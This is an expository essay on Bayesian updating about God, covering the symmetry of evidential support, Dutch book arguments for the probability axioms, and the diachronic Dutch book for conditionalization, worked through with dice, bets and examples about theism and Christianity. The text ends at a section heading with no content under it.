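# Bayesian Updating and Hypotheses about God: Betting Arguments and the Case for Uniform Epistemology

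## Credences, evidence and the question of an exemption for God

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability was published in 1763, after his death. It holds that belief comes in degrees, called credences, written as numbers from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The theory has two main rules. A person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability, and they should change in a fixed way when evidence arrives. Philosophers of religion, both theists and atheists, have used these rules for decades to weigh the evidence about God. Others, also on both sides, think the rules do not apply to that subject. This disagreement is about method, so a person can take either side without deciding whether God exists.

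### A dispute over two dice

Part of the difficulty came up in a May 2025 debate between Matt Dillahunty and Matthew Adelstein. Dillahunty is an American atheist activist and a former president of the Atheist Community of Austin (Jacobsen 2025, *How Matt Dillahunty's Journey as Host of The Atheist Experience*). Adelstein, a theist who writes online as Bentham's Bulldog, studied philosophy at the University of Michigan. They were discussing the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the claims that the constants of physics fall within the narrow range that permits life, and that this is likelier if God exists than if God does not. Dillahunty objected to the next step. He said that A being likelier given B than given not-B does not imply that B is likelier given A than given not-A. Adelstein replied, "Problem, it does."

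Philosophical Muser's *Playing Dice With God Probabilities* (2025) describes the exchange from the perspective of a Christian blogger who had just watched the debate. Dillahunty and Adelstein argued at length, without agreeing, over an example in which John walks up to Jack and sees two dice on the table, both showing six. The question was whether Jack had rolled the dice or placed them. The blogger at first decided that Dillahunty had the mathematics right, but conceded in a note at the end of the post that the inference holds. Adelstein was right, and the proof requires only a few definitions.

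### The definitions

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences obey three axioms: no credence is below 0; a proposition true in every possibility has credence 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Let G stand for theism, the proposition that there is a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Under probabilism, someone with credence 0.3 in G should have credence 0.7 in not-G. A theological hypothesis is theism or any more specific claim about God or God's acts, such as the resurrection of Jesus.

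The conditional credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Thomas Metcalf's *Bayesianism* uses a pack of cards to illustrate how credences should change with evidence. Suppose one card is drawn from a shuffled pack and left face down. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so the credence that this card is an ace should be 4/52, about 0.077. This is the prior, the credence before the evidence. If ten more cards are turned over and none is an ace, the four aces must be among the 42 cards still unseen, so the credence should rise to 4/42, about 0.095. This is the posterior. The general rule, conditionalization, is that a person who learns E and nothing more should set their new credence in H to their old credence in H given E. Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a two-step procedure.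 The credence in every possibility that conflicts with E drops to zero, and the remaining credences are scaled up by a common factor until they sum to 1. The scaling preserves ratios, so a person who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another remains so.

Bayes' theorem is a way of calculating the conditional credence. Since P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H), the definition above gives

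P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given that the hypothesis is true. In ordinary English "likelihood" means probability, which often causes confusion. P(E) is the sum of the probabilities of the two ways E could come about: P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

There is a version in odds, which is easier to use by hand. Write the theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide the one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

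P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. Adelstein uses this form in *A Bayesian Analysis of God's Existence* (Bentham's Newsletter), with the example of a hypothesis that starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1. Evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises the odds to 2:1, a probability of 2/3.

Bayes' theorem follows from the probability axioms and the definition of conditional probability, so anyone who accepts those must accept the theorem. Conditionalization is a separate claim about how a rational person's credences should change over time, and it needs its own argument. The best-known arguments for both rules are betting arguments, in which people who break the rules will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

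### Why support runs both ways

Suppose that P(A) and P(B) both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Write a for P(A), b for P(B), and x for P(A and B). Then P(A | B) is x/b. The part of A that falls outside B has probability a − x, so P(A | not-B) is (a − x)/(1 − b). The premise that both debaters accepted is

x/b > (a − x)/(1 − b).

Multiply both sides by b(1 − b), which is positive, and cancel the term they share. What remains is

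x > ab.

Dillahunty denied that B is more likely given A than given not-A. In the same notation, that claim is x/a > (b − x)/(1 − a). Multiplying both sides by a(1 − a) and cancelling gives x > ab again, so the premise and the conclusion are equivalent. James M. Joyce's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes among the elementary results about evidence that E supports H if and only if E is more likely given H than given not-H, and that if E supports H then H supports E.

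In one of his supposed counterexamples, the blogger observed that smoke is likelier if a house is on fire, yet house fires are rare and smoke has many other sources. This is true, but smoke still makes a fire likelier than clean air does, even though it does not make a fire likely. In another, two dice total seven and the first shows a three. The chance of a seven is 1/6 whether or not the first die shows a three, so the premise that one makes the other likelier is false, and the example does not test the inference.

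Dillahunty may have meant to give a sound warning, that P(A | B) and P(B | A) should not be treated as the same number, but put it badly. Joyce illustrates the difference with a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000, whose probability of dying during the year was about 0.009. Given that the person was 75 or older, the probability of dying was 0.082, but the probability that the person was 75 or older, given a death during the year, was 0.57. Anyone who swapped the last two figures would overstate an old person's risk of dying about sevenfold. Even so, being 75 or older and dying during the year support each other, since each raises the probability of the other.

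The condition x > ab also implies what David Manley, in *God and the Bayesian Conception of Evidence*, calls the goose principle: an observation is evidence for a hypothesis exactly when its absence would have been evidence against it. If a successful experiment would have counted in favour of extrasensory perception, a failed one must count against it, at least a little.

Dillahunty also complained in the debate that theists had not shown God to be even possible, though the lack of such a proof does not show that God is impossible. Michael Huemer (2025), in *The Probability of God*, found the complaint odd, since Dillahunty gave no reason to think God impossible. Huemer knows several arguments that God is impossible, including the old question whether an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. If any of these succeeds, he writes, the prior for God is zero. The proviso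 about 0 and 1 would then apply, and no evidence could count in God's favour, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever Bayes factor multiplies them. But Huemer also grants that all of these arguments are controversial, and a person who finds one fairly persuasive has reason for a low credence, not for a credence of 0.

### Raising a hypothesis without making it probable

In the dice case, take "placed" to mean that Jack set both dice to show six. Two sixes are then certain if he placed them, and have probability 1/36 if he rolled them. The Bayes factor is 36. The blogger supposes that Jack is known for his honesty, and puts the prior for "placed" at 0.001. By Bayes' theorem the posterior is

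(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 1/36 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.02875 ≈ 0.035.

Seeing the sixes makes it about 35 times as probable that Jack placed the dice, though he still almost certainly rolled them. If a known prankster were in Jack's place and the prior were 0.1, the same dice would raise the posterior to 0.8. If John came back later and found two more sixes, and Jack had used the same method both times, the 0.035 would serve as the new prior and the posterior would rise above one half, to about 0.56. The sixes make it likelier that Jack placed the dice for every prior between 0 and 1, but the debaters' question, whether he more probably placed or rolled them, cannot be answered without a prior.

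Joyce distinguishes incremental evidence, the amount by which a piece of data raises a credence, from total evidence, the level of the credence once all the data are in. Manley's lottery example shows how far the two can differ. In it, there are ten million tickets, the probability of a rigged draw is 1 in 10,000, and any cheat is equally likely to favour each ticket-holder. When Jones wins, the probability that someone rigged the draw *for Jones* rises by a factor of ten million, to 1 in 10,000, but the probability that someone rigged the draw at all stays the same.

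The same thing can happen with God. Carrier, who writes against theism, explains that an atheist can accept fine-tuning as evidence for God and remain an atheist because it does not raise the probability far enough. Theists can likewise accept suffering as evidence against God and still believe. Manley points out that people can often agree on whether a fact is evidence for or against God without agreeing on any prior for God, because comparing P(E | G) with P(E | not-G) does not involve one. If Dillahunty had granted Adelstein's inference, he would have conceded much less than he may have feared.

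### Uniform epistemology

Arguments of this kind tend to combine four claims that should be separated. The first is that people have credences about God. The second is that these credences should obey the probability axioms, and the third is that they should change by conditionalization. The fourth is that doing all this properly favours theism, or favours atheism.

Uniform epistemology is the view that the rules for credences in empirical hypotheses also govern credences in theological ones. Stated exactly: for any person, and any theological hypothesis in which that person has a credence,

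- the credence is a degree of belief in the same sense as the person's credence that it will rain tomorrow;
- it should obey the probability axioms, together with all the person's other credences;
- when the person learns exactly E, it should become the old credence in the hypothesis given E.

This method does not settle whether God exists, and people who share it reach opposite conclusions. Adelstein argued in the debate that the evidence puts theism above 50%. Richard Dawkins, quoted at length in Yonatan Fishman's *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews* (2007), calls the existence of God "a scientific hypothesis like any other" and thinks it almost certainly false. Secular Frontier's *Is It a Crock to Use Bayes’ Theorem to Measure Evidence* (2013), written by an atheist, largely accepts the Bayesian approach of Richard Swinburne, the best-known philosopher to use probability in defence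 of theism, but rejects his conclusion.

Uniform epistemology also does not require anyone to have a credence about God. Lin describes a version of probabilism that permits credence gaps, which are propositions in which a person has no degree of belief. Huemer speaks of his prior for God "to the extent that I have one". Someone with a credence of 0.5 in G is as confident of G as of a fair coin landing heads, whereas someone with a gap makes no such comparison. Uniform epistemology does not specify a starting credence either, and Bayesians disagree about that question.

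Conditionalization raises a particular difficulty because most of the evidence in arguments about God is old. People knew that there is life and suffering before they asked how probable either would be if God existed, so there was no point at which they learned these facts and updated. Manley replies that the problem is general. Much of the support for theories in physics and biology also consists of facts that scientists knew before they had the theory. Einstein, for instance, took the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit as support for general relativity. In such cases a person has to reconstruct what credence would have been reasonable with the known fact set aside, which is hard to do impartially. The task is the same for hypotheses about God, although Manley thinks it is especially hard there.

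An exemption from the rules for theological hypotheses would therefore have to rest on some feature that they have and other hypotheses lack. Critics of Bayesian epistemology object that no one has credences exact to many decimal places, or credence 1 in every truth of logic. If those objections succeed, they also apply to credences about the weather, so they give theology no special standing.

Both defenders of religious belief and atheists have proposed exempting religious claims from Bayes' theorem. Metacrock, a blogger who defends religious belief, holds that the theorem suits cancer tests and spam filters but not "realms beyond", of which we know nothing. This exemption shields belief from the calculation. The Secular Frontier author replied that if nobody can tell what to expect from God, fine-tuning cannot support theism any more than suffering can undermine it. On the atheist side,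 a writer at Debunking Christianity (2022) argues that nobody should apply the theorem to miracles such as the virgin birth, and prefers Hitchens's razor, the maxim that what people assert without evidence others may dismiss without evidence. This exemption lets people reject miracle claims without a calculation.

Someone who says science cannot settle whether God exists exempts the question from evidence only if they also say that no evidence bears on it. Fishman quotes the US National Academy of Sciences, which wrote in 1998 that science neither supports nor refutes the existence of a deity, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who assigned science and religion to separate realms. Fishman disagrees with both, and counts a claim as testable if there can be evidence of any kind for or against it. But somebody could agree with Gould about what scientists may pronounce on and still base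 their credence in God on evidence from history, philosophy or personal experience.

Some people who seem to reject Bayesian reasoning about God are also really disputing a prior. In *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares theism to the idea that aliens engineered Napoleon's career, and says explanations involving a powerful hidden being deserve a penalty before anyone looks at the evidence. He adds that a person who could add up the Bayesian evidence precisely would get the right answer. He is giving theism a low prior, which Bayesian rules allow.

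The proposed grounds for a real exemption are these:

- Nobody can settle a bet on God's existence, so arguments from betting do not reach credences about God.
- If God exists, God exists necessarily, as mathematical truths hold necessarily, and intermediate credences are out of place.
- Religious belief is a compartment of its own, and it need not fit with a person's credences about other things.
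- Any prior for God is arbitrary, and so any posterior is arbitrary too.
- Human beings cannot know what God would do, so the likelihoods have no values.
- Miracle claims are so far from ordinary experience that the usual weighing of testimony does not apply to them.
- Belief in God can be properly basic, meaning rational without support from argument or other beliefs, much as trust in one's own memory is.
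- Faith is a commitment or an act of trust, and not an estimate of how probable something is.
- Religious statements do not state facts in the first place, which leaves nothing for a credence to be about.

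## The Dutch book argument for the probability axioms

In the betting argument for probabilism, a person's credences determine which prices for bets are fair by her own lights. If her credences break the axioms, someone can combine bets at those prices into a package, called a Dutch book, that loses her money whatever happens. Nobody knows where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek mentions the theory that it refers to the canny Dutch merchants of the 17th century, but finds it speculative. The term was in print by 1955, when the mathematician Sherman Lehman reported it as bookmakers' slang.

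In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and published the first proof. In *La prévision* (1937), he equated a person's credence in a proposition with the price she puts on a bet on it, and called credences "coherent" if they do not expose her to a sure loss.

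### The theorem and its converse

A $1 bet on a proposition X pays $1 if X is true and nothing if X is false. If someone has credence 0.4 in X, the bet's expected value for her, the average of its payoffs weighted by her credences, is 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0 = $0.40. She should therefore consider $0.40 a fair price and be as willing to sell the bet as to buy it at that price. The seller receives the price immediately and pays the buyer $1 if X is true.

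The Dutch book theorem is that if a person's prices break any of the three axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees her a net loss. The proof takes the axioms one at a time.

- No credence is below 0. If she values a bet on X at minus $0.20, she will pay someone $0.20 to take it from her. She then loses $0.20 if X is false and $1.20 if X is true.
- A proposition true in every possibility has credence 1. If she values a bet on "either God exists or God does not" at $0.90, she will sell it for $0.90 and must then pay out $1. If she values it at $1.10, she will buy it for $1.10 and get back $1.
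- Credences in propositions that cannot both be true add up. Suppose that A and B are two such propositions. A bet on A and a bet on B, held together, pay exactly what a single bet on "A or B" pays. If she prices the single bet above the sum of the other two, she will buy it and sell the separate bets. She loses the difference immediately, and all later payments cancel. If she prices it below the sum, the same trades in reverse have the same result.

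In *Coherence*, Brian Skyrms illustrates a violation of the addition rule with a bookmaker who deals in contracts that each pay a pound of gold. The bookmaker values a contract on the horse Stewball at one ounce, a contract on Molly at one ounce, and a contract on one or the other winning at four ounces. A customer with no opinion about the horses can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell the bookmaker the combined contract for four, and repeat the trade with the proceeds.

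The Dutch book theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them were also open to a sure loss. Hájek compares this to arguing that we should keep a rule because anyone who breaks it will eventually die, when those who keep it will die too. The converse theorem shows that if a person's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Lehman and John Kemeny proved it independently in 1955. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) presents the two theorems together, as a proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for a set of fair prices.

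Wolfgang Schwarz's decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a short proof of the converse, that if your credences obey the axioms, no package of bets at your fair prices is certain to lose money. Each bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero. When credences obey the axioms, the expected value of several bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so the package also has an expected value of zero. A package that lost money in every possibility would have an expected value below zero, so there can be no such package.

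Both theorems depend on the wording of the second axiom. Susan Vineberg notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* that if the axiom covers only the truths of elementary logic, a person can obey it and still be certain to lose by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". If God's existence is a necessary truth, as many theists hold, the wording also affects which credences in God's existence the axioms allow.

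### More confident of Christianity than of God

Suppose that Ruth has credence 0.4 in Christianity and 0.3 in theism. She may have formed the two opinions on different occasions, one after reading about the historical evidence for the resurrection and the other after reading about the problem of suffering. Take Christianity to include the claim that theism is true, so that Christianity cannot be true unless theism is. At her own fair prices, Ruth buys a $1 bet on Christianity for $0.40 and sells a $1 bet on theism for $0.30. There are three possible outcomes:

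| What is true | Bet on Christianity, bought for $0.40 | Bet on theism, sold for $0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity, and so theism | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | −$0.10 |
| Theism, but not Christianity | −$0.40 | −$0.70 | −$1.10 |
| Neither | −$0.40 | +$0.30 | −$0.10 |

Ruth loses at least $0.10 in every case.

Theism is true if Christianity is true, or if God exists and Christianity is false. These two cases exclude each other, so by the addition rule Ruth's credence in theism should be the sum of her credences in them. That gives 0.3 = 0.4 + x, where x is her credence that God exists and Christianity is false. So x would have to be −0.1, but the axioms don't allow a credence below 0. Ruth therefore cannot keep both the 0.4 and the 0.3 and obey the axioms, whatever else she believes.

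If Ruth lowers her credence in Christianity to 0.2 and makes the same two trades at her new prices, the totals for the three rows become +$0.10, −$0.90 and +$0.10. Her credences in the three outcomes are now 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the expected value is $0.02 − $0.09 + $0.07 = 0. She may still lose money, but she is no longer certain to. She could also have kept her credence in Christianity at 0.4 and raised her credence in theism to 0.4 or more. The axioms don't determine which correction she should make.

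### The premises

The theorem is a piece of mathematics, and a conclusion about how people ought to think requires more. In a simple form, the argument is:

1. A person's credences fix the prices at which bets are fair for her: with credence p in X, the fair price of a $1 bet on X is $p, whether she is buying or selling.
2. If her credences break the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees her a loss. If they obey the axioms, there is none.
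3. Being open to a guaranteed loss in this way is a rational defect.
4. So credences that break the probability axioms are rationally defective.

The theorem holds whatever the propositions are about. Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Joachim will pay £50 for a £100 bet on the two together and sell a £100 bet on her being an astrophysicist for £40. He loses £110 if Sarah is an astrophysicist but not a climate activist, and £10 otherwise. These are the same as Ruth's losses, apart from the currency and the scale, because the proof uses only the fact that one proposition entails the other.

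Anyone who wants to exempt theology from the probability axioms must therefore deny either that credences about God fix fair prices or that such credences are defective if they allow a sure loss. The reasons for the denial must not apply equally to credences about Sarah's career. The point that nobody can settle a bet on God's existence is an objection to the link between credences and prices.

Schwarz grants that the link between credences and prices fails for some propositions. He may be very confident that he will buy no bets today, but it would be foolish to pay close to £1 for a £1 bet on it, because buying the bet would make the proposition false. He still thinks credences about one's own betting should satisfy the axioms. Consistency requirements on belief should be "topic-neutral", he writes, so if they hold for the propositions that bets can test, they hold for the others too. Someone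 who wants to exempt beliefs about God from the axioms could reject this assumption, but they would have to explain why consistency should vary with subject matter. It is not enough to point out that bets on God are awkward.

### Refusing to bet

Ruth loses nothing if she does not bet. She may think gambling is a sin, or she may notice that the two bets together guarantee a loss and decline them. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but it is hardly a reason to stay away. The seriousness of such a threat depends on how likely it is, and most people rightly think they are unlikely to meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit their credences.

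In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended the argument by considering someone who must post prices and then accept whatever bets an opponent chooses at those prices. They argued that it would be irrational for such a person to post prices that break the axioms, and that the lesson carries over to people who are free to decline bets. Vineberg finds this unconvincing, partly because the best price to post may not match the most reasonable credence. Suppose a person must post a price on a statement that she knows is either a truth of logic or a contradiction, but she has no evidence as to which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she does better to guess and post either $0 or $1. But a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty.

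The same credences also make a sure gain possible, which anyone who defends the argument on grounds of self-interest has to address. If Ruth sells the bet on Christianity for $0.40 and buys the bet on theism for $0.30, every sign in the table changes, and she wins $0.10, $1.10 or $0.10. Hájek named this a "Czech book". If being open to a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, being open to a sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them.

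Vineberg's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Hájek's repair, which is to suppose that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A bet is favourable to a buyer if it costs less than her fair price. Everyone can then make a sure gain, including people whose credences obey the axioms. Such a person will pay $0.90 for a bet that pays $1 whether or not God exists, and she is certain to make $0.10. Sure gains therefore no longer distinguish people who break the axioms from people who obey them. The risk of a sure loss still does, because every bet that a coherent person accepts has an expected value of zero or more, and such bets cannot add up to a loss in every possibility.

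This removes the symmetry, but it does not show that Ruth's beliefs are at fault, because holding a belief can have bad consequences without the belief being flawed. David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone who violates probability theory. Breaking the axioms in such a country would be unwise, but the threat of torture has no bearing on whether the axioms are correct rules for belief.

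### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Ramsey thought it would be absurd for a person's choices to "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", as they would if the person broke the laws of probability. He rested his case on this absurdity rather than on the danger of losing money. Skyrms develops the idea by treating the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of a deeper fault, which is that the person puts two different values on the same thing.

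A $1 bet on theism has exactly the same payoffs as a pair of $1 bets, one on Christianity and one on "God exists and Christianity is false". Ruth values the pair at $0.40 or more, because the bet on Christianity alone is worth $0.40 to her and the other bet can only add to that. But she values the single bet on theism at $0.30, so she has put two prices on the same payoffs. On this reading, it does not matter that she can refuse to bet, because her valuations are inconsistent whether or not anyone offers her one. It also does not matter that a Czech book would make her richer, since it would exploit the same inconsistency in her favour.

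The step from the separate bets to the pair is the most disputed part of this reading. Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher have denied that the value of a set of bets must be the sum of the values of its members. In Hájek's example, two prizes are each too small to pay a bus fare but together are enough to get someone home. Skyrms replies that such cases show only that money is a poor measure of value. He compares them to adding a quart of water to a quart of alcohol, which makes less than two quarts of liquid but does not refute arithmetic. If the payoffs are measured in utility, meaning how much a person values an outcome, then the value of the pair is by definition the sum of the values of the two bets.

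The reply works, but it makes the argument depend on a theory of utility. The usual way to define utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she had utilities, along with credences that obey the probability axioms. Hájek observes that a person who accepts this proof already has an argument for probabilism and hardly needs the Dutch book. Skyrms accepts a version of this point and thinks that serious criticism of Dutch books has to question utility theory as well.

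Brian Hedden found another place where the argument assumes something close to its own conclusion. The calculation that made $0.40 the fair price for a credence of 0.4 gave a weight of 0.6 to the possibility that X is false. This assumes that a person with credence 0.4 in X has credence 0.6 in not-X, which follows from the axioms. Someone who has credence 0.3 that God exists and 0.3 that God does not exist, and who has not yet accepted the axioms, might fairly object that the first premise already assumes she is wrong.

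Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, accepts that a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency but denies that it is an inconsistency of preferences. He asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If such a being were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had never valued a bet. He proposes a looser link between credences and odds, in which a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that it would justify a person in regarding them as fair, other things being equal. If one set of credences sanctions odds that guarantee a loss, the credences themselves are defective. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach offer a related version, in which a person's credences are the odds she takes to be fair. Someone in Ruth's position then takes a set of odds to be fair when they cannot all be fair, which is very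 like believing statements that cannot all be true.

Vineberg and Maher doubt that either version avoids relying on preferences. A person can have a credence without having a notion of a fair bet. To judge whether a bet is fair, she must also know what the payoffs are worth to her, which depends on what she wants. In 2004 Christensen revised his argument to begin with "simple agents", who want only money and value every dollar equally. Vineberg replied that a simple agent would do well to break the axioms if she were surrounded by bookmakers whose bets guaranteed her a gain for doing so. The fault would then lie in the combination of the agent's beliefs, desires and circumstances. Vineberg allows that the argument succeeds under idealised assumptions. If credences guide the valuation of options in the standard way, then credences that break the axioms produce faulty valuations.

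Pettigrew thinks the problem is worse, because no account of the link between credences and bets makes the argument work. If the link is that a person with Joachim's credences will necessarily accept the bets, it is false, because a mental state can have every other mark of a credence without leading to a bet. If the link is that Joachim ought to accept them, the argument undermines itself. Once it has shown that his credences are irrational, he ought to correct them, and the corrected credences will not require him to accept both bets. The last possibility is that each credence gives him *some* reason to accept a bet, which other reasons may outweigh. Pettigrew finds this plausible but too weak to show that the credences are irrational. If someone believes that a car is two years old, she has some reason to pay £5,000 for it. If she also believes that it has done 200,000 miles, she has some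 reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief in turn would lose her £4,500, yet it is not irrational to hold both.

Pettigrew's objections apply to beliefs about astrophysicists as much as to beliefs about God, and they do not excuse Ruth's credences. Christianity cannot be true unless theism is, and Pettigrew himself starts from the judgement that Joachim's credences are irrational, which have the same structure as Ruth's. He objects that bets do not explain why such credences are irrational. Accuracy arguments are meant to explain this without bets.

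## The betting argument for conditionalization

The probability axioms constrain a person's credences at one time. Someone could obey them every day and still go to bed with credence 0.3 that God exists and wake up with credence 0.9, having learned nothing overnight. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that no betting argument could rule out such a change. Five years later, David Lewis wrote one in a course handout. Lewis recalls in *Why conditionalize?* that he thought the argument was well known and reconstructed it only because he could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973, with full credit to Lewis. The argument uses a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

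### Planning to ignore the evidence

Hannah has credence 0.5 in theism (G). She is waiting for the result of a trial in which strangers pray for hospital patients. Let E be the proposition that the trial finds a benefit. She thinks E has probability 0.8 if God exists and 0.2 if not (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic). Her credence in E is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and her credence in "G and E" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Her credence in G given E is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and her credence in G given not-E is 0.2. But Hannah has decided to keep her credence in G at 0.5 whatever the trial finds.

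A conditional bet on G given E is a bet on G whose price the seller refunds if E is false. Hannah's fair price for a $1 conditional bet is $0.80, because the bet has the same payoffs as two ordinary bets combined. One pays $1 if G and E are both true, and the other pays $0.80 if E is false. She values each at $0.40.

The bookmaker makes up to three trades with her, each at a price that she considers fair at the time.

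- Before the result, he sells her the conditional bet on G given E for $0.80.
- Also before the result, he sells her a side bet for $0.15 that returns $0.30 if E is true.
- If the trial finds a benefit, he buys a $1 bet on G from her for $0.50, since her credence in G is still 0.5.

| What is true | Conditional bet | Sale of a bet on G | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and G | +$0.20 | −$0.50 | +$0.15 | −$0.15 |
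| E but not G | −$0.80 | +$0.50 | +$0.15 | −$0.15 |
| Not E | $0 | no sale | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |

Hannah loses $0.15 in every case. If E is true, the bet on G she bought and the one she sold cancel out, so settling them doesn't require knowing whether God exists.

The same strategy works for any gap d between a person's present credence in G given E and the credence she plans to have in G after learning E. If E is true, she loses d by buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one, but the side bet pays her d. Her net loss is therefore the price of the side bet, d × P(E), whether or not E is true. For Hannah, this is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If her planned credence were higher than her conditional credence, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.

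Hannah also plans to ignore a negative result, so the bookmaker can take more from her without a side bet. He sells her the conditional bet on G given E for $0.80 and buys from her a conditional bet on G given not-E for $0.20. Only one of these bets will go ahead. After the result, he reverses that bet at $0.50, so she loses $0.30 either way.

Hannah's mistake is that she thinks E four times as likely if God exists, but plans to respond as if it were no likelier. In other cases, she could conditionalize without changing her credence in G. If she thought E equally likely with or without God, her credence in G given E would be 0.5, and she would conditionalize by staying at 0.5. If she were certain of G, she would conditionalize by remaining certain. As with the probability axioms, Skyrms traces the sure loss to two prices for the same bet. A bettor who knows Hannah's rule can bet with her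 on G given E either by making the conditional bet today or by setting money aside to bet on G if E turns out to be true. Her price is $0.80 for the first and $0.50 for the second.

### Why a conditionalizer is safe

In 1987 Skyrms proved the converse, that nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book of this kind against a person who obeys the axioms and plans to conditionalize. Suppose Hannah plans to move to 0.8 if the trial finds a benefit and to 0.2 if it does not. After a positive result, she will sell a bet on G for $0.80, which is what she paid, so the bookmaker gains nothing by waiting. He can replace any bet he would make with her after the result with conditional bets made today at the same prices. His strategy is therefore equivalent to a set of bets made at one time, and Lehman and Kemeny's theorem rules out a sure loss from those.

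Patrick Maher objected that a person like Hannah would see the loss coming and refuse the early bets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, replied that refusing does not help her, because the bookmaker can wait. If the trial finds a benefit, he will offer her $0.50 for a bet on G, and she will then think the offer fair. By her present credences, however, that bet would be worth $0.80, so the sale would cost her $0.30 on average. Since E has probability 0.5, refusing to bet today has an expected cost of $0.15, the same amount she would lose for certain by betting. If the bookmaker adds a tiny premium to each trade, she will even prefer the sure loss, because it involves more trades. The bookmaker also has a good reason to wait, because if he shares her original credences and conditionalizes, he expects to make $0.30 from the purchase.

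Skyrms concluded that, in this kind of situation, conditionalization is the only updating rule that is safe from a Dutch book. He did not take this to show that everyone must have an updating rule, or that a person should avoid such losses at any cost.

In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, Calum McNamara and Snow Zhang discuss a different kind of apparent counterexample, which involves "if" statements. Before a fair die is rolled, a natural credence in "if it lands even, it lands six" is 1/3. Most people would move to 1/2 on learning that it landed above three, and to 0 on learning that it landed on three or below. Those two results are equally likely, so the later credences average 1/4, but conditionalization requires an average of 1/3. The intuitive credences therefore look open to a Dutch book, but McNamara and Zhang argue that they are not. If they are right,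 there may be sensible exceptions to conditionalization for statements such as "if God exists, there is an afterlife", but the exceptions would be due to the word "if" and would apply equally to dice.

### The bookmaker must know the rule

The bookmaker profits because he knows in advance what Hannah will do. If she moved to 0.8 after a positive result, he would have no cheap bet to buy, and the side bet would have earned her $0.15. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument therefore does not apply to people who break conditionalization without having planned to. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes three norms that often go by the same name, which govern how people actually update, how they plan to update, and how they are disposed to update. The betting argument bears directly on plans and dispositions. If Hannah had no plan, heard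 the result and stayed at 0.5, she would still break the norm for actual updating, but no bookmaker could have counted on it.

If anything, this assumption fits religious belief better than it fits science. Few physicists have decided what credence they will have in a theory after each possible result. But a person who announces that no evidence will change her opinion about God has stated her updating rule in advance. Unless her credence is 0 or 1, or she thinks that no possible evidence bears on the question, a bookmaker who knows this rule can offer her bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss.

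The argument also assumes that the rule gives one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew finds this hard to justify, since many Bayesians allow a wide choice of starting credences and could allow some choice in updating too. Suppose that a positive result would move Hannah's credence to either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The bookmaker has no guaranteed profit, because the two credences average 0.8 and Hannah can treat the shift itself as further evidence. This loosens the rule a little for every subject, but it does not help someone who will stay at 0.5 whatever the evidence.

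Hannah must also have assigned the evidence a probability above 0 beforehand. Someone who had never thought about prayer trials has no conditional credence for the bookmaker to exploit. The claim that human beings cannot know what God would do amounts to saying that theology always fails this assumption, and it needs separate examination. Probabilities of 0 are a smaller difficulty. They arise whenever scientists measure a continuous quantity, since each exact value has probability 0. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla extends both theorems to such cases.

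### Uncertain and mistaken evidence

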